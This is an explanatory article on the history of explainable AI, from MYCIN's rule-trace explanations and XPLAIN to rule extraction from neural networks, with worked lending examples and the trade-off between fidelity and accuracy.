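# Explainable AI before it had a standard vocabulary: rule extraction and the origins of post-hoc, model-agnostic, local and global explanation

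## The current terms and the problem they describe

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops ways to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns black boxes, which are models whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Researchers now describe explanation methods with four pairs of terms: post-hoc or transparent, model-specific or model-agnostic, local or global, and surrogate or original model.

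The vocabulary is recent, but researchers faced the same choices decades earlier. They faced them first when they tried to make rule-based programs explain their advice, and then when they derived symbolic rules from trained neural networks, which is called rule extraction. Comparing the old distinctions with the new ones requires a little knowledge of machine learning and a fairly exact understanding of the current terms.

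### Classifiers, trees and networks

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It receives each case as a list of values, called features. For example, a lender might use a classifier to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" based on three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a steady income, has savings, and has missed a payment in the past year.

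Training a model means fitting it to examples. The lender supplies past applications, each labelled with the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs closely match the labels. The model is then judged by its accuracy on applications that were not used in training. Craven's (1996) doctoral thesis on rule extraction, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, adds the criterion of comprehensibility, or how easily a person can inspect and understand the model.

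An if-then rule states conditions and a conclusion, such as "if the applicant has a steady income and has missed no payment, then approve". A decision tree arranges such conditions as branching tests. Each internal node holds a test, each branch is a possible result, and each leaf carries a class. The top node of the lender's tree tests for a steady income, and applicants without one go to "refuse". The next node tests whether the others have missed a payment, and those who haven't go to "approve". The rest reach a last test, on savings, which sends applicants with savings to "approve" and those without to "refuse". Every path from the top node to a leaf is an if-then rule.

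A unit in a neural network reaches its output by arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and turns the total into an output called its activation. In the simplest kind of unit the activation is 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. Suppose that 1 means "approve", that each feature counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that training has produced these values:

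total = 4 × (steady income) + 3 × (savings) − 2 × (missed payment) − 3

with approval whenever the total is above zero. An applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and no savings gets 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and so a refusal. Savings would raise the total to 2 and turn the refusal into an approval. Three yes-or-no features allow eight different applicants, and for all eight the unit and the tree give the same answer. They are the same classifier in two notations, and most people would rather read the tree.

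A full network arranges many such units in layers. An input layer holds the features, one or more hidden layers combine them, and an output layer gives the decision. The hidden layers are needed because, as Craven explains, a network without them can only draw straight-line boundaries between classes. Most networks replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve so that backpropagation, the usual training method, can calculate how the error would change with each weight and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

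### Why a trained network is hard to read

Craven gives three reasons, which still hold. One is the number of parameters. Typical networks of the mid-1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases, and although a single weight is usually easy to interpret, nobody can keep thousands in mind. Networks have since grown, and Molnar (2025) notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a widely read textbook, that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications.

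Features also interact. Even in the lender's small tree, a missed payment disqualifies an applicant with a steady income only if the applicant has no savings. Hidden units allow much stranger combinations. In a large network, an existing debt might count against a low earner but in favour of a high earner with a long record of repayment, so the effect of debt cannot be read from any one weight.

The last difficulty is that a network often represents a concept, such as "financially stable", as a pattern of activation across many hidden units, each of which also helps represent several other concepts. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Labelling the units one at a time may therefore not produce labels that mean anything to a loan officer.

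Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, write that a model can be a black box because of its size, deliberate concealment or technical illiteracy. Even a four-line scoring formula is a black box to an applicant if the vendor keeps it secret. A procedure that reads the weights can help with a complex model, but only if the weights are available. Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish two things that may be opaque: how training on the data led to these particular weights, and why the finished model gives this output for this input. The explanation methods discussed here mostly deal with the finished model.

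Craven's reason for using a network instead of a tree was that networks predict better on some problems than methods that learn trees or rules. Mumuni and Mumuni's (2025) survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still describes a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but notes that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. A lender would have to test on its own data whether a network predicts better. Suppose it does this, finds that a network with forty features beats the tree, and switches. The network then turns down an applicant who has a steady income, a missed payment and no savings, and the applicant wants to know why.

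### The four distinctions

Three of the four pairs appear as standard axes in current surveys. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for analysing tissue samples, classifies every method by stage (intrinsic or post-hoc), type (model-specific or model-agnostic) and scope (local or global). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses much the same three axes, which it calls timing, model dependence and scope, and adds the form of the explanation, such as rules or examples.

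#### Post-hoc or transparent

A transparent model is simple enough for a person to understand directly; many authors call it intrinsically interpretable. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. The lender could have answered the applicant by reading out the path through its old decision tree: steady income, missed payment, no savings, refuse. Now it has to run a separate procedure to get a reason for the network's decision.

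The two terms are not strict opposites, because "transparent" describes a model and "post-hoc" describes how an explanation is produced. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, notes that post-hoc methods also work on transparent models. Transparency also comes in degrees, and Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if any. Nobody can grasp a decision tree with a thousand nodes as a whole, but anyone can follow a single case through it.

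#### Model-specific or model-agnostic

A model-specific method works for only one kind of model, usually because it uses the model's internal parts. A model-agnostic method works for any kind because it needs only inputs and outputs. For the refused applicant, a model-specific method might work back through the network's weights to calculate how sensitive the score is to each of the forty features. A model-agnostic method would change an answer on the form, run the network again and check whether the decision flips. The same test would work on the old tree or on a vendor's secret formula.

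Molnar describes model-agnostic methods in four steps: sample data, intervene on it, get the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregate the results. In permutation feature importance, for example, the lender would take a batch of past applications, shuffle the incomes among the applicants, rerun the network and measure how much the error rises. A large rise means the network relies heavily on income. This approach makes model-agnostic methods flexible, but Mumuni and Mumuni also see an advantage in access to the inside of a model, which can produce a better-tailored explanation.

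#### Local or global

In current use, a local explanation concerns one prediction, or the model's behaviour near one input. An example is "You would have been approved without the missed payment." A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs, for example how it treats missed payments across all applicants.

A true local explanation can be false as a general statement. If the network resembles the old tree in this respect, the missed payment decided this applicant's outcome but would have made no difference to a neighbour with the same income and some savings. In Molnar's account, global explanations describe average behaviour across a dataset, and an average may not fit any particular applicant. Some methods fall between local and global. Innani and colleagues add a regional level, which in their field means part of a tissue slide or the whole slide.

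#### Surrogate or original model

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate another, so that people can read it in the other's place. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the method, using car insurance pricing as its example. The modeller trains the black box, runs a set of cases through it and records its predictions, then trains a readable model to reproduce those predictions from the same cases. The lender would end up with a small tree that imitates the network, trained on the network's decisions rather than the correct answers.

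The obvious measure of such a tree is fidelity, the share of cases on which the explanation and the explained model give the same output. If the tree matches the network on 940 of 1,000 applications, its fidelity is 94 per cent, and for the other 60 applicants it explains a decision they did not receive. Even when the outputs match, the network may have reached its output differently from the tree.

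Cynthia Rudin, a prominent critic whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, objects that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. In the three-feature example, the tree agrees with the single unit on every possible applicant, so the lender could discard the unit. But the tree is easier to read, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still be useful. With forty features, a small tree is unlikely to match the network on every applicant, and the lender would then have to decide how much disagreement to accept.

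Surveys rarely treat this pair as a separate axis. Innani and colleagues, for instance, mention surrogate fitting as one of the model-agnostic techniques. The distinction is still needed because the same tree can be used directly as a predictor or as a surrogate for a black box. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) excludes trees and rules used directly as predictors from its list of post-hoc methods, but includes those that stand in for a black box. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a method that works only on decision trees and calls it conditionally model-agnostic, because the tree may be a faithful enough surrogate for some other model.

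The pairs combine fairly freely, as the lender's options show.

| What the lender does | Post-hoc or transparent | Specific or agnostic | Local or global | Model examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the application down its old tree | Transparent | Model-specific | Local | Original |
| Traces the score back through the network's weights | Post-hoc | Model-specific | Local | Original |
| Changes one answer and reruns the network | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | Original |
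| Shuffles incomes and measures the rise in error | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Global | Original |
| Trains a small tree on the network's decisions | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Global | Surrogate |
| Fits a simple formula to the network's outputs for very similar applications | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | Surrogate |

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, reports that work on explanation methods is commonly organised by the first three pairs, but finds no consensus on the words "interpretability" and "explainability". Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some reverse the order, and some use the two words interchangeably. The axes also do not always separate methods cleanly. Molnar points out that multiplying each feature in a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values. People usually regard Shapley values as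 a model-agnostic method, but here they come from reading the coefficients of a transparent model.

### A short chronology

- From the 1970s, programmers built expert systems, which applied if-then rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, and equipped some of them to explain their own conclusions.
- In 1988 Saito and Nakano published what Craven counts among the first methods for extracting rules from a neural network.
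- In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed a taxonomy of such methods, which Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, took up again three years later.
- In 2004 van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described software for military simulations and games. Their title is the earliest use found of the name "explainable artificial intelligence".
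- From 2016 the present terms converged. That year brought LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", a method with two of the current terms in its name, and over the next four years a run of surveys made the vocabulary standard.

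## Explanations in expert systems

Expert systems of the 1970s stored knowledge as if-then rules that specialists supplied and programmers typed in. The simplest way to explain a system's advice was to record the rules that led to it and print them in English. For the next twenty years, researchers argued over whether such a record gives users what they need.

### How MYCIN replayed its rules

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infections. Its explanations grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule behind the program's current question, at first as LISP code. The group saw that an English version would partly justify the question to physicians. Randall Davis then replaced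 RULE with WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of reasoning, and added HOW to move down it.

The commands work because MYCIN applies its rules by backward chaining. The program starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and collects the rules that draw conclusions about that goal. If a condition in one of these rules is still unknown, it becomes a new goal, and the program collects the rules for it in the same way. If there are none, the program prompts the physician for the information.

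Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation that has reached its fifteenth question: did the patient catch the infection in hospital? Two rules connect this question to the program's main goal:

caught in hospital? → Rule 037 → category of the organism → Rule 003 → identity of the organism

When the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays Rule 037 and lists the conditions it has already established separately from the one it still needs. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard stain), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which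 measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if all the conditions definitely hold.

If the user asks WHY again, MYCIN explains the next step up its chain of reasoning. The category is used to identify the organism, and MYCIN displays Rule 003, which compares the organism with known members of its category.

The physician then traces the reasoning further back by typing HOW and the number of a line in an earlier answer. For the line stating that the organism is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for "facultative" and .2 for "anaerobic". For the line about the stain, the answer is "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

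MYCIN takes all these answers from a record called the history tree. Each node represents a goal and stores the question or rules the program used to pursue it, whether each rule succeeded, and why any rule failed. To answer WHY, the program looks up the rule that made the current goal necessary and the higher goal that rule serves. To answer HOW, it finds the node for the fact in question and retrieves the question or rules that settled it. It produces the English text from templates for the roughly 60 building blocks of its rules, so programmers can add a rule without writing an explanation for it.

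MYCIN therefore shows the user the actual rule it ran. Unlike a surrogate model, its trace is not an approximation, so fidelity is hardly an issue.

Physicians could also type questions in ordinary English, which the program matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words. In one example, a physician asks how MYCIN concluded that an organism is *E. coli*. The answer lists the physician's own earlier suggestion, with a certainty of .3, and three rules that raised the certainty to .47, .55 and .74. To explain why it had not reached another conclusion, MYCIN looked for what had blocked the rules that would have supported it.

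A question about the current case had to name an item in it, such as ORGANISM-1. MYCIN treated all other questions as being about its general medical knowledge. When asked how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it listed the relevant rules and added that they generally use the site of the culture, the stain and the organism's shape. Researchers would now call an answer about ORGANISM-1 local. Scott and colleagues instead distinguished "dynamic" knowledge, which belongs to one consultation, from "static" knowledge, which is the same in all of them. Answers drawn from static knowledge are only loosely comparable to today's global explanations, because they quoted MYCIN's rules and tables and did not describe its behaviour across patients.

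### What the rules left out

William Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations when he built GUIDON, a program meant to train medical students using MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) traces the problem to knowledge that the rule writers had used but never written down.

In one of his examples, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. The user types WHY three times. The program needs the answer to determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. It needs that to determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids, and it needs that in turn to apply Rule 543. Under that rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids and the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial,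 the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella* (.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

The student can now see which rule the program is using, but not why steroid use is evidence for these bacteria. Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria normally present in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN does not contain this explanation, so the student cannot get it by asking WHY repeatedly.

Clancey calls the missing reasons "support knowledge" and shows their practical value with a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician needs to know this to judge when breaking the rule is justified, such as when the infection might kill the child.

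MYCIN's rules also left its strategy implicit. The program establishes that a patient has meningitis before it tests whether the meningitis is bacterial, because the people who wrote the rules put the conditions in that order. They were sensibly working from the general to the specific, but that plan appears only in the order of the clauses. Another rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, although it looks like medical evidence.

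Some of the order in which MYCIN asked questions had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when someone had entered the rules. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, this was because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. A trace would show the sequence correctly, but a student might still think the order mattered for diagnosis.

Clancey's remedy was to store the different kinds of knowledge separately. He and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, after many hours of asking the people who wrote the rules what they had meant. NEOMYCIN has an explicit hierarchy of diseases and a set of general strategic rules that mention no particular disease. One of these rules is to pursue any unusual causes. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the disease's unusual causes in the hierarchy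 and investigates each one. Because the strategy is stored separately, the program can display it and a student can apply it to other diseases.

Clancey describes a smaller demonstration program meant to supply the missing medical reasons. It took MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and restated their conditions as steps in the course of an infection: organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. It explains the rule about alcoholism on the grounds that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. The explanation leaves out how the organisms get from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

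Clancey says the diagnostic rules omit these causal steps because a physician often cannot observe them. A physician usually infers from the diagnosis how the bacteria entered the body, so the route is of little use in reaching that diagnosis. He also found that physicians asked to justify rules they trusted were often slow and tentative, or could not do it. He doubted that one set of rules could both lead quickly to a diagnosis and serve as a model of the disease. If he was right, a satisfying explanation will often contain knowledge that the program did not use.

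### Generating the program from its reasons

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to keep the reasons for a program's steps together with the program. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Some patients are more sensitive to it than others. The program already produced explanations by translating its code into English. If a physician asked why it requested the level of calcium in the blood, the explanation was that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium.

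In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports that some asked how the program calculated a figure, which it could explain. Others asked for reasons. When one asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The trials were informal and he did not formally analyze them, but they showed that users asked questions a translation of the code could not answer.

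The translations also contained too much. The account of how the program had checked for one thyroid condition mostly described adding entries to internal lists and removing them. A physician would have had to guess from a "factor of reduction" of 0.67 that the program was going to lower the dose. Swartout compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe successfully without knowing why it calls for baking powder. The programmer knew the reasons for each step when writing the code, but the program does not need them to run.

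His system, XPLAIN, therefore wrote the code itself and kept a record of how it had done so. It started from two stores of knowledge. The domain model held causal facts about the heart and the drug, and the domain principles described general ways of achieving a goal. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxic effects had three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate toxicity.
- **Rationale:** look for a finding that can cause a dangerous change which too much of the drug can also cause.
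- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it.

XPLAIN searched the domain model for facts that fitted the rationale. Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium and too much digitalis have the same effect. Low potassium and high calcium both fitted the rationale, so XPLAIN produced one piece of code to check potassium and another to check calcium. It continued to break goals into smaller ones until it reached operations the computer could carry out directly, and saved the whole tree of goals.

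When a physician asked why the finished program requested the potassium level, XPLAIN located the current step in the tree and found the principle that had produced it. It then explained that low potassium and digitalis can each lead to fibrillation, so the program would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the physician then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer noting the similarity to potassium. Labels on each method let XPLAIN leave record-keeping out of its explanations.

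Swartout's system derived each step from the reason it later gave, so the two always matched. But someone first had to write down the causal facts and principles in a form from which a computer could write a program. Swartout set aside several hard problems in automatic programming, and his system rewrote major portions of the old advisor but not all of it. The match between reason and step did not guarantee good medicine, since an error in the domain model would produce both a faulty program and a faulty justification. Clancey's meningitis rules probably would not have suited this method, because physicians did not derive them from causal principles when they made a diagnosis.

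### Reconstructing an explanation

Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, treated explaining a conclusion as an entirely separate problem, to be solved after the expert system had finished. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. Their system, REX, uses a separate knowledge base to build an account that leads to the expert system's conclusion. The account can reorganise the expert system's reasoning or add to it, and need not follow the same path.

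Suppose MYCIN has asked about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, ear infections and steroids, in the order of its rule numbers, and has concluded that treatment should cover *E. coli*. A trace would include every rule it tried. A reconstructive explainer would start from the conclusion and the patient's data and build a short argument that the patient has meningitis and takes steroids, that steroids weaken the defences against bacteria that already live in the body, and that *E. coli* is one of these bacteria. This argument leaves out the fruitless questions about crowding and alcohol, and adds the step about how steroids affect the body's defences, which MYCIN's rules do not contain.

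The short argument is clearly better for a physician who wants to know whether the advice makes medical sense. People also explain themselves in much the same way. When Clancey asked physicians to justify a rule, they put together reasons they had not gone through when using it. His demonstration program similarly described the course of an infection, which had played no part in MYCIN's calculation.

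The drawback is that the argument may not describe how the system reached its conclusion. Suppose a programmer later deletes the steroids rule by mistake, and MYCIN now suggests *E. coli* for the same patient only because of an unrelated rule about burns. The explainer still has the patient's data and its own medical knowledge, so it may still present the argument about steroids. The physician would then accept the advice for a reason MYCIN had not used, and the explanation would not reveal that the rule was missing.

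Swartout had already described a simpler form of this danger. Many programs answered questions with "canned text", sentences that a programmer had written in advance and attached to parts of the code. Since a programmer could change the code without changing the sentences, nothing guaranteed that the text matched what the program did. A reconstructive explainer is far more flexible than canned text, but people still maintain it separately from the program, so the two can also fail to match. It also takes substantial resources because, according to Fennel and Johannes in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Wick and Thompson's approach requires an explanation system that can solve the original problem itself.

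How much the gap matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A reconstructed argument may serve education very well, but it is nearly useless for debugging, where the engineer needs to know which rule ran. Persuasion is the most troubling case, because a clear and medically sound argument that has no connection to the program's reasoning can persuade a physician who should have been suspicious.

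Kühn and Birk (1993) took up this approach in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applying it to plans for machining parts on a lathe. Their tool worked out lines of reasoning that could have led to the plan, without using the planner's trace. That may be enough in an engineering workshop, because an engineer can use a good reason for a plan even if the planner reached the plan another way. Post-hoc explanations of trained models involve the same choice between reconstructing a plausible line of reasoning and tracing the actual one.

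### Where the name "explainable AI" came from

The name "explainable AI" came from military simulation. Full Spectrum Command was a training game in which a US Army captain commanded a company of about 120 computer-controlled soldiers in urban combat. Its software broke each order into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building, for instance, became one task for the squad securing the perimeter and another for the squads assaulting the building. A player could find it hard to see how individual soldiers' behaviour followed from the order, and might blame the software for a failed mission.

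The "Explainable AI" feature that van Lent and colleagues described in 2004 logged shots, units and tasks during the mission. Afterwards it marked nine types of event on a timeline, such as casualties and the first contact with the enemy. The player could stop the replay at any moment, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon: its mission, the status of that mission, how it was organised, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. The program answered by filling in a prepared sentence with details from the log. Each answer concerned one platoon at one moment, so it would now be called a local explanation, though the designers did not use that term.

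Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep the captain's attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. People watching the soldiers had not been able to see those departures, which is a strong argument for accurate traces.

The feature had the weakness that Clancey had found in MYCIN two decades earlier. It could show that a platoon would secure the perimeter before the assault, but not why that order was necessary, because the tasks contained no reasons. Van Lent and colleagues proposed a remedy much like Swartout's, in which a planner would derive both the behaviour and the explanation from first principles, so the two were sure to match. They had no direct evidence that the existing explanations helped anyone. The Army Research Institute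 evaluated the game in 2003 but did not mention the feature in its results.

The follow-up project tried to build an explanation system that would work with different simulations. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that this depended on how a simulation represented behaviour. If its code has a soldier throw a grenade before the team enters a room but doesn't record why, no explanation system can recover the purpose. An expert then has to write the goals and conditions into a separate description, and someone has to update it whenever the behaviour changes.

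Core and colleagues also state that van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso coined the term "explainable artificial intelligence". Van Lent co-wrote both papers, so this is partly his own testimony, but it is consistent with the earliest use found, which is in the 2004 paper. The adjective "explainable" was older, and van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso list the Explainable Expert System, by Swartout, Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore, among the work that motivated theirs. Core and colleagues define the new term as summarising the events of a simulation, flagging the important ones and explaining what computer-controlled characters did. Those characters followed tasks that people had written by hand. The term was not connected with trained classifiers until later, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it for a programme on machine learning.

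## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

MYCIN could print the rules behind its advice because people had typed them in, but a trained neural network contains only weights. In the late 1980s researchers began to derive rules from trained networks. Craven later defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. The description is usually a set of if-then rules. Each rule lists conditions on some of the inputs that guarantee a particular output, whatever the other inputs are.

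### A worked example with five inputs

Craven illustrates the task with a single output unit that receives five yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x5. As in the lender's unit, yes counts as 1 and no as 0:

total = 6 × x1 + 4 × x2 + 4 × x3 + 0 × x4 − 4 × x5 − 9

The output is true when the total is above zero. Three rules describe when this happens:

- If x1, x2 and x3 are all yes, the output is true.
- If x1 and x2 are yes and x5 is no, the output is true.
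- If x1 and x3 are yes and x5 is no, the output is true.

A rule is valid if the output is true for every case that meets its conditions. In the second rule, the conditions contribute 6 + 4 − 0, and the constant brings the total to 1. The rule does not specify x3 and x4, which together can add from 0 to 4, so the total lies between 1 and 5 and the output is always true. Craven gives the maximum x3 and x4 can add as 6, but their weights are 4 and 0. This error does not affect the rule's validity, which depends only on the lowest total.

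For a single unit, the lowest total is easy to find. It occurs when every open input with a positive weight is no and every open input with a negative weight is yes. In the first rule, the conditions give 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5, and the total falls to its minimum of 1 if x5 is yes. The third rule works out the same as the second because x2 and x3 have the same weight.

A valid rule is maximally general if removing any one of its conditions would make it invalid. The second rule passes this test:

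| Conditions | Lowest total | Highest total | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 yes, x2 yes, x5 no | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| x1 yes, x2 yes | −3 | 5 | No |
| x1 yes, x5 no | −3 | 5 | No |
| x2 yes, x5 no | −5 | 5 | No |

Adding "x4 is yes" to the rule would leave it valid but no longer maximally general, because x4 has no effect on the total. A rule can require each of the five inputs to be yes, require it to be no, or ignore it, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sets of conditions. Only 21 of them are valid rules for a true output, and only the three listed above are maximally general. The output is true in 8 of the 32 possible cases, and those three rules cover all 8, so they describe the unit completely.

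The rules can also be merged. Each requires x1 to be yes and two of these three conditions to hold: x2 is yes, x3 is yes, x5 is no. A single rule can replace them by requiring x1 to be yes and at least two of the three conditions to hold. Researchers call the "at least two of three" requirement an m-of-n rule, meaning that at least m of n listed conditions must hold.

Most networks have hidden layers and produce a graded output, so a rule has to describe the network together with the procedure that turns its output into a decision, such as predicting "true" whenever the output exceeds 0.5. Craven points out that a finite number of rules can always describe a network exactly if it has discrete inputs and a fixed set of classes. But if the lender's forty features are all yes-or-no questions, they allow about 1.1 trillion different applicants. The shortcut for finding the lowest total also fails,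 because one input can raise the activation of one hidden unit and lower that of another. Even if someone found the exact rules, there might be far too many to read, and the lender would have to accept an approximation.

### Why people wanted the rules

One reason for extracting rules was trust. Andrews and colleagues warned in their 1995 survey that neural networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. Craven gives the example of medical diagnosis, where users want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on it.

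Extracting rules from networks also seemed likely to ease the hardest part of building an expert system, which was getting knowledge out of experts. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes an early attempt by Stephen Gallant, who trained a network to link symptoms, diseases and treatments. When the network reached a conclusion, Gallant's program could produce an if-then rule for it. Doctors judged the rules "reasonable", but many were not pertinent, and Gallant recommended the system as a tool for knowledge engineers rather than a replacement for them.

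Other researchers started with an expert's rules and used training to correct them. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* summarises one such system, KBANN. The expert's rules set the network's initial weights, and training on examples then adjusts those weights. To see how training has changed the original rules, the expert needs the trained network converted back into rules.

Rules are also easier to reuse than weights. Craven mentions transferring part of a solution to a related task and translating it into a database query. He also cites a calendar program whose designers chose a method that learns separate rules because users' habits change. They could check each rule and replace outdated ones. With a network, they would have to find the weights that represent one habit, and those weights probably also represent others.

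Finally, a network might pick up something in the data that people had missed. Baron reports on a network that Bochereau and Bourgine trained to choose the opening bid in bridge from a player's hand. They found that the total input to one hidden unit rose in proportion to the hand's points, and that other hidden units counted the cards in each suit. Bridge players already use points and suit lengths to choose a bid, so this was a rediscovery, but it suggests that training can produce concepts an expert would recognise.

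### Four criteria for judging extracted rules

Baron wrote in 1994 that the quality of a set of rules was still hard to measure. Often the best evidence was that experts found the rules reasonable. Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria in their 1995 survey, and Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) calls these the field's prevailing framework.

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity works as it does for a surrogate model, with the rules in the surrogate's place:

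fidelity = (test cases on which the rules and the network agree) ÷ (all test cases)

The formula for fidelity does not include the correct answer. If the network wrongly refuses an applicant and the rules do the same, that case raises the rules' fidelity and lowers their accuracy.

Rules are consistent if the rules extracted after each training run classify the test cases the same way, even if their wording differs. Consistency depends partly on the network. If two training runs produce networks that classify some applicants differently, perfectly faithful rules will too. The fourth criterion is comprehensibility.

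Fidelity and accuracy are easy to confuse, but a high score on one only loosely limits the other. Suppose the lender tests its network on 1,000 past applications, each of which should have been approved or refused. The network decides 900 correctly, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. The extracted rules agree with the network on 950, so their fidelity is 95 per cent.

To work out the accuracy of the rules, the lender has to look at the 50 disagreements. Because there are only two classes, either the network or the rules must be right in each one. If the network was right in all 50, the rules get 50 fewer answers right than the network, for a total of 850; if it was wrong in all 50, they get 50 more, for a total of 950. Their accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent.

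If the disagreements fell at random, about 5 of the 50 would be among the network's errors. The rules would then get 900 − 45 + 5 = 860 right, or 86 per cent. To be more accurate than the network, the rules would have to disagree with it mostly where it is wrong. This can happen when the network has fitted chance patterns in its training data that a short set of rules cannot reproduce.

### Rules for networks and rules using networks

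Zhou argues that nobody should try to maximise fidelity and accuracy together. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules can give the network's answer, which improves fidelity, or the correct answer, which improves accuracy, but not both. Rules extracted from an imperfect network therefore cannot score 100 per cent on both measures. Perfectly faithful rules would be exactly as accurate as the network. Several groups had extracted rules that were more accurate than their networks, so making those rules perfectly faithful would have made them less accurate.

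He then distinguishes two reasons for extracting rules. Someone who wants an accurate classifier that people can read is extracting rules *using* a network. The network is only a tool, so the rules don't have to agree with it, and Zhou would drop fidelity from the four criteria. Someone who wants to understand how a trained network works is extracting rules *for* the network. Those rules should copy the network's mistakes, so here he would drop accuracy instead.

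He had faced the question in his own work. A method he published with two colleagues in 2003 produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and the reverse in another. The four criteria did not establish which was better.

The lender's figures confirm the first step but also limit it. Rules that copy every decision of the network have a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90. Rules that are always right have an accuracy of 100 per cent and a fidelity of 90. Each of the network's errors can count towards only one of the two scores, so:

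accuracy of the rules + fidelity ≤ 100% + accuracy of the network

For this network, fidelity and accuracy cannot add up to more than 190 per cent, which still allows 95 per cent on both. Zhou writes that it is in many cases impossible to obtain high fidelity and high accuracy together. How often that is true depends on how accurate the network is and on what counts as high.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on the 100 applications that the network got wrong. On the other 900, the rules are right exactly when they agree with the network. Suppose a first set of rules disagrees with the network on 200 applications, of which the network had decided 180 correctly. Its fidelity is 80 per cent and its accuracy is 74 per cent. Correcting 100 of those 180 mistakes raises fidelity to 90 per cent and accuracy to 84 per cent. A developer at this stage can improve both at once, and the choice between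 them becomes pressing only when the rules already match the network closely.

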